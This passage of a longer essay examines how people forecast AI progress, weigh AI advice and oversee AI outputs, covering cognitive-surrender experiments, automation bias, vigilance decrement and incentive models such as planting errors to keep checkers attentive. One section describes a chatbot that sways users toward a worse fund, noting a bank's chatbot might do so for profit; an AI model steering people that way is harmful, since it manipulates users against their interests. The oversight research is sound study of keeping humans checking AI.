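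People can also trust an exponential curve too much. Greenblatt thought AI might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but it didn't. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Even if AI's time horizon on the benchmark is growing just as METR measures it, a manager can't assume that the messier work in her office will follow the same curve.

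### How well experts predicted AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made predictions about AI, climate change and other subjects. They included experts in those fields and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their predictions on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known.

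Four of these questions concerned AI's results on three language-model benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The four results were not independent, since anyone who misjudged the general pace of AI would get all four wrong, so it is fairer to count them as one large miss. Treating them as independent would exaggerate the error, because it would put the chance of all four happening at about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

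The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Exponential growth bias therefore can't fully explain their errors. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule did well partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

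Later surveys asked about shorter periods. In one reported by Epoch AI, 421 people made predictions about 2025, and most expected rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round that began on 20 April 2026, when the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours.

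| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened in July 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
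| Best score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| Share of Americans naming technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% | Epoch AI |
| Longest horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |

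People who predicted benchmark scores a year ahead did fairly well, but they did worse on revenue and public opinion. Their revenue forecasts were too low for two reasons. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was months out of date, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters also expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold in a year. The old figure explains only a small part of the miss, because tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

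Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to correct for an accelerating trend. In January 2026 the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 because growth seemed to be speeding up. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66, and in March she raised her guess to more than 100. In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models could finish tasks that take about a working week. If that means 40 hours at a 50% success rate, her January forecast was too low and her March forecast may prove too high.

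AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In the summer of 2025, the expert panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. There are seven of these problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. The median estimate was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. The proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed on 20 November, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

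However, the panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute agrees, which takes at least two years from publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who gave 40%, thought this might explain why other forecasts were so low. It doesn't explain a separate forecast on the website Metaculus, which still put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis at about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, cautions that many Metaculus users don't update their old predictions, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. Surprise then pushed forecasts the other way. Within about a week, the chance betting markets gave that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an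 overreaction.

Among the panel's experts, 58.3% expect AI to make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Only 36.9% of the public agree, and 39% expect people to get worse. Nobody gets prompt feedback on a 20-year prediction, so by Kahneman and Klein's conditions neither group's intuition deserves much trust. Success on short-term questions doesn't help much in choosing between them either, because in the 2022 tournament it had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks.

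### Does more information make people decide worse?

Fast change also gives people more to read. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), Herbert Simon argued that information uses up the attention of those who receive it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". A new information system saves attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. So an AI that condenses forty emails into three lines helps a manager, but one that drafts forty more emails for her to approve gives her more to read.

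In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler made the broader claim that too much change in too short a time overwhelms people, damaging their health as well as their ability to make decisions. He also helped popularise the term "information overload".

Simon's claim has good support. *Driven to Distraction* (Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh, 2009) studied how share prices respond when companies announce unexpected profits. When many other companies reported on the same day, prices reacted less at first and drifted further afterwards. Investors had the information but apparently too little attention to use it at once, even with money at stake.

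The evidence for Toffler's thesis is weaker. He drew on research linking recent changes in people's lives to illness. One such study, of about 2,700 American sailors, found a correlation of only about 0.12, so life changes accounted for little more than 1% of the variation in illness. Having more options doesn't reliably make people choose badly either. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, although results varied widely. Some situations exceed people's limited attention, but it doesn't follow that a faster-changing society leaves them generally unable to decide.

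### Earlier alarms, and how people adapted

Complaints about overload are much older than computers. In 1545 the Swiss scholar Conrad Gessner complained about the confusing abundance of books that printing had produced. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. The psychologist Amy Orben uses Preston's study in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) to show how similar worries return with each new medium.

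These failures are only a limited reason to doubt confident predictions of disaster. Some alarms came to nothing because people acted on them. Gessner responded by compiling a huge bibliography, and later readers gained better indexes and journals that reviewed new books. But the first such journal appeared in 1665, 120 years after his complaint. Readers had time to adapt because printing changed slowly, whereas the accountant may have a few months before her next model arrives.

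Some institutions have adapted much faster. The Riemann proof consisted of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It was far too long for anyone to read and came without an ordinary paper to explain it. Independent groups endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The checking programs pass Simon's test, since they take in millions of lines and return a verdict. Mathematicians had built these tools years before they needed them for this proof, but most decisions, such as whether a firm should hire a particular applicant, have no equivalent program to check them.

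Combining many people's judgements also helps. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. As of May 2026, top human forecasters still beat individual AI systems on Metaculus, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). Averaging forecasts, however, removes noise but not bias, as happened with the insurance premiums. The expert panel's forecast for the end of 2026 was already a median, yet AI had almost reached it 18 days after the survey opened.

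The accountant can deal with some of this herself. She could keep 50 questions from her own work that she knows the answers to, and put them to each new model on the day she gets it. She would quickly learn whether her old lessons still hold, although these questions can't reveal faults in the kinds of work she has only just begun to give the model.

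## How people weigh advice from an AI, and when deferring is rational

Once the accountant has tested her new model, she still has to decide what to do when its answer differs from hers. Suppose she estimates that a client will owe £40,000 in tax, the AI estimates £60,000, and she settles on £45,000. She has moved a quarter of the way towards the advice. Psychologists call this fraction the weight on advice:

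$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}} = \frac{45{,}000 - 40{,}000}{60{,}000 - 40{,}000} = 0.25$$

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it outright. The average weight can mislead. If 60 people ignore the advice and 40 adopt it, the average is 0.4, although nobody moved 40% of the way towards the advice.

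### How much weight advice deserves

The best weight depends on how large each source's errors usually are. Suppose that neither the accountant nor the AI is biased, that their errors are independent, and that their estimates scatter around the truth with variances $\sigma_H^2$ (hers) and $\sigma_A^2$ (the AI's). If she puts weight $w$ on the AI's estimate, the variance of her final estimate is $(1-w)^2\sigma_H^2 + w^2\sigma_A^2$. This is smallest when

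$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_H^2}{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_A^2}$$

If her errors have a standard deviation of £20,000 and the AI's have one of £10,000, the best weight to put on the AI's estimate is 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8. The errors in her final estimates then have a standard deviation of about £8,900, so including her own estimate improves on the AI's alone, even though her errors are typically twice as large.

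People tend to give advisors less weight than this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) notes that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an advisor's answer. If the accountant did that, her standard deviation would be £13,700. If she didn't know which of them was better and took the average, it would be £11,200.

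The formula changes if she and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, for example because both rely on the same faulty invoice. With a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, the best weight becomes

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_H^2 - \rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_A}{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_A^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_A}$$

As the correlation $\rho$ rises from 0 to 0.5, the weight she should give the AI's estimate rises from 0.8 to 1, at which point her own estimate adds nothing. An AI that had already made the best possible use of everything she knows would produce a correlation of exactly 0.5. So before she sets her own view aside, she needs to know both how accurate the AI is and whether it has taken her information into account.

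### From automation bias to algorithm appreciation

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because of a fire warning that his other instruments contradict. Later research seemed to point the other way. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, an influential finding of that work was that people forgive an AI's errors less readily than a human's. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, an effect called algorithm appreciation.

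These results are compatible, because people's attitudes depend on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, by MIT Sloan's count, and concludes that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and that the task doesn't call for personal treatment. For example, they may want an AI to forecast share prices but prefer to discuss their marriage with a human. Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covered 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, of about a fifth of a standard deviation. This aversion varied greatly with context and was changing fast.

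People can like a source of advice without following it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people rated an AI's advice above a human's, but neither kind changed how much they gave to charity. People can also follow advice without being able to tell whether it is good. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), 118 students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions and then revised their answers after seeing advice. The weight they gave the advice did not differ significantly according to whether it was correct.

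### Shaw and Nave's experiments on cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what happens when people can consult an AI while they are still working out an answer. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, and distinguish it from "cognitive offloading", in which a person delegates part of a task but keeps thinking about it. In three experiments, 1,372 people each tried to solve seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

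In Study 1, 121 people worked alone and 238 could open a chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions randomly made the AI give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation either way. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the AI got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so their catch rate was about 20% and their false override rate about 7%.

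Access to the AI also raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

However, the 79.8% figure overstates the AI's influence. The AI's wrong answers were ones that people find tempting anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who typed "10 cents" after the AI suggested it might have given the same answer without the AI. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

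Study 2 gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut accuracy on a puzzle without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%, partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. Under time pressure, people who used the AI at least twice still got 71.3% right when it was correct, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. They were no more likely to follow a wrong answer than people with unlimited time (72.3% against 74.6%), but when they rejected a wrong answer, they were less likely to find the right one themselves.

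In Shaw and Nave's Study 3, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They overrode 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among people without rewards or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones rather than more suspicious of the AI overall. Because the same participants received both the rewards and the feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects.

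### When access to an AI pays

These results allow a simple calculation of when access to the AI is worth having. Let $q$ be the probability that the AI is right, or one minus its error rate $p$. On the figures from Study 1, access raises a person's accuracy if

$$71.0\,q + 31.5\,(1-q) > 45.8 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q > \frac{45.8 - 31.5}{71.0 - 31.5} \approx 0.36$$

So access to the AI raises average accuracy once the AI is right more than about 36% of the time. Even in the experiment, where the AI was right only about half the time, access raised average accuracy from 45.8% to about 51%. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, accuracy would be about 67%. People who copied every answer would need an AI that was right more than 45.8% of the time to do better than they would alone. The 36% threshold is lower because people didn't always consult the AI and sometimes rejected its answers.

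| Shaw and Nave's experiment | Accuracy without AI | When AI is right | When AI is wrong | Access pays if the AI is right more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

People who do better alone need a more accurate AI to benefit from its advice, as the last row shows. People given rewards and feedback did not benefit from an AI that was right half the time.

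The calculation treats every mistake as equally serious and ignores both the time people save or spend and any lasting effect on their skill. It also assumes that people would follow a better or worse AI just as often as they followed this one, and that its mistakes would be as tempting as those in the experiment. Sampling error alone could move the 36% by about ten percentage points in either direction.

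The threshold can be much higher elsewhere. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot raised the share of good choices by just over 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund, and lowered it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. Access to the chatbot would therefore improve choices on average only if it promoted the better fund at least about 60% of the time. A bank's chatbot could do so less often, because the bank might earn more by selling the worse fund. The chatbot had just as much influence when people knew that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

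### Surrender or sensible delegation?

Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be reasonable, and their data fit reasonable deference as well as they fit surrender. Suppose a woman solves 46% of such puzzles and believes, from using chatbots at work, that an AI solves 90%. Suppose also that their errors are independent. When their answers differ and one of them is right, the odds are about 11 to 1 in favour of the AI. If she knows nothing else, she should follow it. She would then follow most of its wrong answers too, because she doesn't know that Shaw and Nave rigged it.

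Shaw and Nave classify following a wrong answer as surrender and correcting it as offloading, which gives 73.2% surrender across the three experiments. But surrender is supposed to be a way of thinking, and this method records only how an episode ended, so it doesn't settle how often people surrendered. It counts someone who carefully checks an explanation and still falls for it, and leaves out someone who blindly copies a correct answer.

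People could have checked these puzzles in seconds, though. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20. The rise in overrides in Study 3 suggests that many people could catch such errors but hadn't bothered to. Still, skipping the check may be sensible for someone with nothing to gain from a correct answer.

A better test is whether people rely on an AI more when they have evidence that it is accurate. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people handed decisions to the AI more often the more accurate they thought it was. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether people learn from an AI's record. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions, then discussed five of them with an AI and learned the correct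 answer after each discussion. In the first four discussions, the AI was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it argued against the student's answer to a question the student had felt unsure about. Students switched to the AI's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong.

The students had learned something, but probably too little. If a student's past experience amounted to nine right answers and one wrong one, after four more errors she could still expect the AI to be right 64% of the time (9 out of 14). However, an AI that is wrong 10% of the time makes four independent errors in a row only once in 10,000 tries, so she should have suspected that this AI was unlike the ones she knew.

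People who got no feedback didn't learn at all. A consistently wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a consistently right one. In each case the AI agreed with people on two of the first four questions and disagreed on the other two, so they could only have told which kind of AI they had from the quality of its arguments. The result shows that people couldn't recognise a false argument from its content, but not that they ignored a bad record, because they had no record to go on.

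### Advice that is almost always wrong

Marcoccia and colleagues tried to rule out sensible delegation by using an AI that was almost always wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always invented an answer. Participants could decline to answer any question, and the researchers measured how often they did.

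Access to the AI made people far less willing to say "I don't know". In Study 1b, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people with access declined only 3%. In Study 2, among the half of participants who had nothing at stake, access raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale but lowered the share of questions answered correctly from 28% to 10%. With access, they answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI must have led some people away from correct answers they would otherwise have given.

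The other half of the participants in Study 2 gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. Without AI, they got 33% right, got 46% wrong and declined 21%, for an average loss of 1.3 cents per question. With AI, they got 17% right, got 81% wrong and declined 2%, for an average loss of 6.4 cents. They asked for advice slightly less often than people with nothing at stake, but declined hardly any more often. When Study 3 reminded people of the payments before every question, the share they declined with AI available rose from 2% to 8%, far below the 41% among those without AI. The results were similar in Study 4, where the AI's answer appeared automatically.

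Whether it makes sense to trust advice depends on what a person has reason to believe about it, so Marcoccia and colleagues shouldn't have ruled out sensible delegation as an explanation for these results just because the advice was usually wrong. Nobody told the participants that this AI was unreliable or gave them feedback. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried some leading models on the same questions, all of them failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. A participant who expected that kind of performance had good reason to answer. Average confidence was 73.5 and a right answer gained as much as a wrong one lost, so answering also fitted the average participant's beliefs, though she was too confident.

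A design like this can show how much damage a bad AI does before people notice, and that people can stop admitting they don't know something when an answer is available. It can't show whether people would be better off without AI in general, because it measures the harm from wrong advice but not the benefit from right advice. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually correct. Even if people did, this would often be harmless, since they would usually have a correct answer to give.

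### Should an authority's answer replace one's own reasons?

Philosophers debated deference to experts long before chatbots existed. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski defended preemptionism, the view that when someone recognises that an authority is more reliable than she is, the authority's judgement should replace her own reasons rather than add to them. The main argument appeals to track records. If a doctor is right more often than her patient, a patient who sometimes follows his own hunches will be wrong more often than one who always accepts the doctor's diagnosis.

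Defenders of the total-evidence view, including Jennifer Lackey and Katherine Dormandy, reply that an authority's judgement is very strong evidence but only part of the evidence. A person who has set her own reasons aside has no way to notice when the authority is wrong. The same is true of a radiologist who signs her software's reports out of habit.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this dispute to AI systems that outperform experts. He thinks the objections to preemptionism become stronger, because an AI may give no reasons and show no hesitation, and its general success may lead people to assume that it has considered everything they know. A doctor who sets aside her own reasoning for an unexplained verdict has no other grounds for the diagnosis. Lange therefore proposes that people defer to a proven AI by default but reconsider when the question lies outside the area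 in which it was validated, when there are signs of bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or when they have evidence that the AI has plausibly not considered.

In practice, Lange's view is closer to preemptionism than it sounds, because the user accepts the AI's answer outside those four situations. Preemptionists can accept three of his exceptions, since these concern the reliability of the source, and some preemptionists already allow a person to withdraw her trust on such grounds. The main disagreement is over the fourth exception, which concerns evidence on the question itself that the AI may have missed.

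The track-record argument assumes that mixing in a less accurate opinion makes the result worse. The formula for weighting estimates shows that, at least for numerical judgements, this is true only in some cases. The accountant did best by giving her own estimate a weight of 0.2 when her errors were independent of the AI's, but including her estimate made the result worse when the AI had already used everything she knew. So neither view is always correct, and the right policy depends on how much a person knows that the AI doesn't.

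A person must either accept or reject an AI's answer to a yes-or-no question, so they should usually accept it unless they have strong private evidence against it. The faint shadow on the radiologist's scan made it more likely than not that the software was wrong, so she should override it even if its general record is better than hers.

The total-evidence view requires users to judge for themselves whether the AI has missed something, and those who wrongly believe they have special evidence will override good advice. A preemptionist can argue that such people would do better with a cruder rule, just as the courier did better with the city average than with her own five deliveries. But that argument works only if the AI has a track record on the kind of case in question. Lange thinks few current systems meet this standard, although narrow medical-imaging tools that have undergone rigorous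 clinical validation come close.

### Making people answer first

In an article by Wharton Executive Education (2026), Nave describes a good AI system as one that helps people when it is right and doesn't harm them when it is wrong. Cognitive forcing is meant to achieve this by making people think before they can use the advice. The simplest version requires them to record their own answer first. Other versions make them wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it.

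*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested all three with 199 people. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion together with an explanation. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, but Shaw and Nave found that such people were already less likely to be misled. Cognitive forcing may therefore be least helpful to people who are easily misled.

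Answering first can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, a small study by Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional finding before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. They seem to have become attached to their own findings. The extra step didn't slow them down overall.

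Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the AI's error rate. Suppose that answering first raises the share of AI errors an overseer catches from 20% to 30%, and the share of correct answers she wrongly rejects from 7% to 10%. If the AI is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, she catches 20 more errors and rejects 24 more correct answers. If it is wrong in only 20 cases, she catches 2 more errors and rejects about 29 more correct answers. In the second case, answering first makes sense only if missing an error is much worse than rejecting a correct answer.

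Answering a question before consulting an AI does not protect people who have little confidence in their answer. Everyone in Jones and colleagues' experiments answered before talking to the AI, and many still adopted its false claims. Most research on the weight of advice also has people answer first, which may be one reason they appear much more stubborn there than in Shaw and Nave's experiments, where they could ask the AI before forming a view.

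The main drawback for the radiologist would be the time required. Studying each of her eighty scans for five minutes before seeing the software's verdict would take six hours and forty minutes. If the hospital hid the verdict on only a random tenth of them, these unaided readings would take forty minutes. Those eight readings a day would also give the hospital a record of how accurate she is without the software and how often the two make the same mistakes, which it can't get from reports she writes after seeing the verdict.

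## Why people stop checking an AI that is usually right

After eighty reports, a radiologist may look less closely at the next scan because her attention is slipping without her noticing, or because she has sensibly concluded that she is unlikely to find an error by studying it for five more minutes. The hospital needs to know which, because better pay can change what she decides to do but may not restore lost attention.

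### Attention and rare targets

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. He had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive for so long, according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*. People miss more signals as time passes, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

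People searching images for targets miss a larger share of them when targets are rare, even when the image stays on the screen until they move on. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that when Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1% in a simulated baggage check, the miss rate rose fourfold. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer, and that radiologists can miss up to 30% of rare targets.

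As an AI improves, its errors become rarer. This rarity may cause an overseer to catch a smaller share of them, even if she is as willing to check as before.

Some of these misses come from sound reasoning. Suppose a smudge is four times as common on scans with a bleed as on clear ones. If half of all scans show a bleed, a scan with a smudge has an 80% chance of showing one. If only 1% do, the chance is about 4%. A radiologist who ignores more smudges when bleeds are rare is following Bayes' rule, although a 4% chance may still justify a second look.

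That can't explain misses by people who never looked at the target. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students searching for a T or an O among similar letters. The students missed 32% of the targets and had never looked at more than half of the ones they missed. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most such misses to mind wandering.

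The effect is hard to remove. Becker and colleagues list several remedies that failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger monetary rewards for rare targets improved detection, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward. Incentives can therefore reduce the problem but probably not eliminate it.

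### When checking no longer pays

An overseer whose attention never lapsed would still have less reason to check a better AI. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model a worker who receives an AI's output and chooses how much effort $e$, between 0 and 1, to spend checking it. Her employer can't observe her effort. In the simplest version, her catch rate equals her effort, so the final output is correct with probability $1 - p(1-e)$, where $p$ is the AI error rate. Effort costs her $e^2/2$, which can be thought of in dollars. If she earns $R$ for each correct output, her expected gain is

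$$R\,[1 - p(1-e)] - \frac{e^2}{2}$$

A little more effort raises her expected pay at the rate $Rp$ and her cost at the rate $e$, so her best choice is $e = Rp$, up to the maximum of 1. The employer must pay $5 per correct output to get an effort of 0.5 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and $500 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time.

| AI error rate | Catch rate if pay stays at $5 | Outputs still wrong after checking, at $5 | Pay per correct output needed for a 50% catch rate |
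|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 0% | $2.50 |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | $5 |
| 5% | 25% | 3.75% | $10 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.95% | $50 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | $500 |

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the human–AI contracting paradox. Paying a worker for accuracy mostly rewards her for answers the AI would have got right without her. At an error rate of 0.1%, the employer spends almost $500 per output to get effort that costs the worker 12.5 cents.

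Yin and colleagues prove a general version. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs and the worker cares only about average pay, then keeping her effort above some fixed level requires an expected payment of at least

$$\mathbb{E}[W] \geq \frac{C}{p}$$

where the constant $C$ depends on the level of effort. An employer could try something cleverer, such as a large bonus for a perfect month. Yin and colleagues show that the expected payment still grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, for any rule that looks only at which outputs were correct and never pays less for more of them. The minimum they prove for such rules rises much more slowly, however. For a worker who values every extra dollar equally, it is $C\log(1/p)$, which triples when the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, whereas $C/p$ rises a hundredfold.

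Both results depend on the assumption that pay can't fall below zero. If the employer could fine the worker $500 for each error that got through, she would again choose an effort of 0.5 at an error rate of 0.1%, and her fines would average only 25 cents per output. But few people would accept a job that pays cents per task and carries $500 fines, and a fine works only if somebody eventually discovers the error. Doctors face a similar penalty, since a missed diagnosis can lead to a lawsuit. Conscience can have the same effect, because a radiologist who would be horrified to miss a bleed already has a reason to check. The paradox should therefore be worst in anonymous work where nobody traces errors back to the person who approved them.

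Less checking isn't always a loss. In the table, where pay is constant, the share of wrong outputs falls from 5% to 0.1% as the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, even though the worker almost stops checking. But the loss is serious when errors are very costly. If each error costs the employer $500 and the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, an effort of 0.5 saves 25 cents per output and costs the worker half that. The check is worth doing, but getting the worker to do it would take pay of $500 per output, which no employer would offer.

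These calculations assume that the worker knows the AI's error rate. If that rate rises from 1% to 5% and she still checks with an effort of 0.05, she misses errors in 4.75% of outputs, compared with 3.75% if she had known and adjusted her effort. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how such misjudgements can determine whether a better AI improves joint results.

People may also stop checking abruptly. In the model by Huang and colleagues, arbitrarily small differences in how well people can check lead to sharply different behaviour. One worker may verify the AI's work while another, equally conscientious but slightly worse at finding errors, hands over the task and checks nothing.

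According to a summary in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, Bastani and Cachon say firms may limit or delay their use of AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Firms also benefit from AI that is predictably weak at certain tasks, because people then know where to look for errors. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 10 errors. If the errors could be anywhere, a firm must pay people $50 per correct output to get them to catch half the errors. If all 10 fall within 50 recognisable cases, the error rate there is 20%, and paying $2.50 per correct output on those cases is enough.

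Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion from data. People put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, and the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. How well this policy works depends on how well the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy, because nobody would check the cases where it was confident but wrong.

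### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors as a remedy. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a small share $\rho$ of tasks whose right answer is already known, and pays the worker a bonus $b$ for each one she corrects. She doesn't know which tasks these are, so she must choose one level of effort for all of them. In the simple version, her best effort is $e = \rho b$. With 5% planted tasks and a bonus of $10, effort is 0.5, and the expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × $10, or 25 cents per task. The AI's own error rate doesn't appear in the formula, so the incentive doesn't weaken as the AI improves.

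Ordinary spot checks can easily miss a worker who has stopped checking the AI. If a supervisor re-examines a random tenth of the outputs, the AI will have got nearly all of them right, so a worker who copied its answers will usually pass.

If the worker only approves or rejects, the employer must also deduct pay for false overrides. Otherwise the worker could reject everything and earn 50 cents per task with no effort, twice what careful checking earns.

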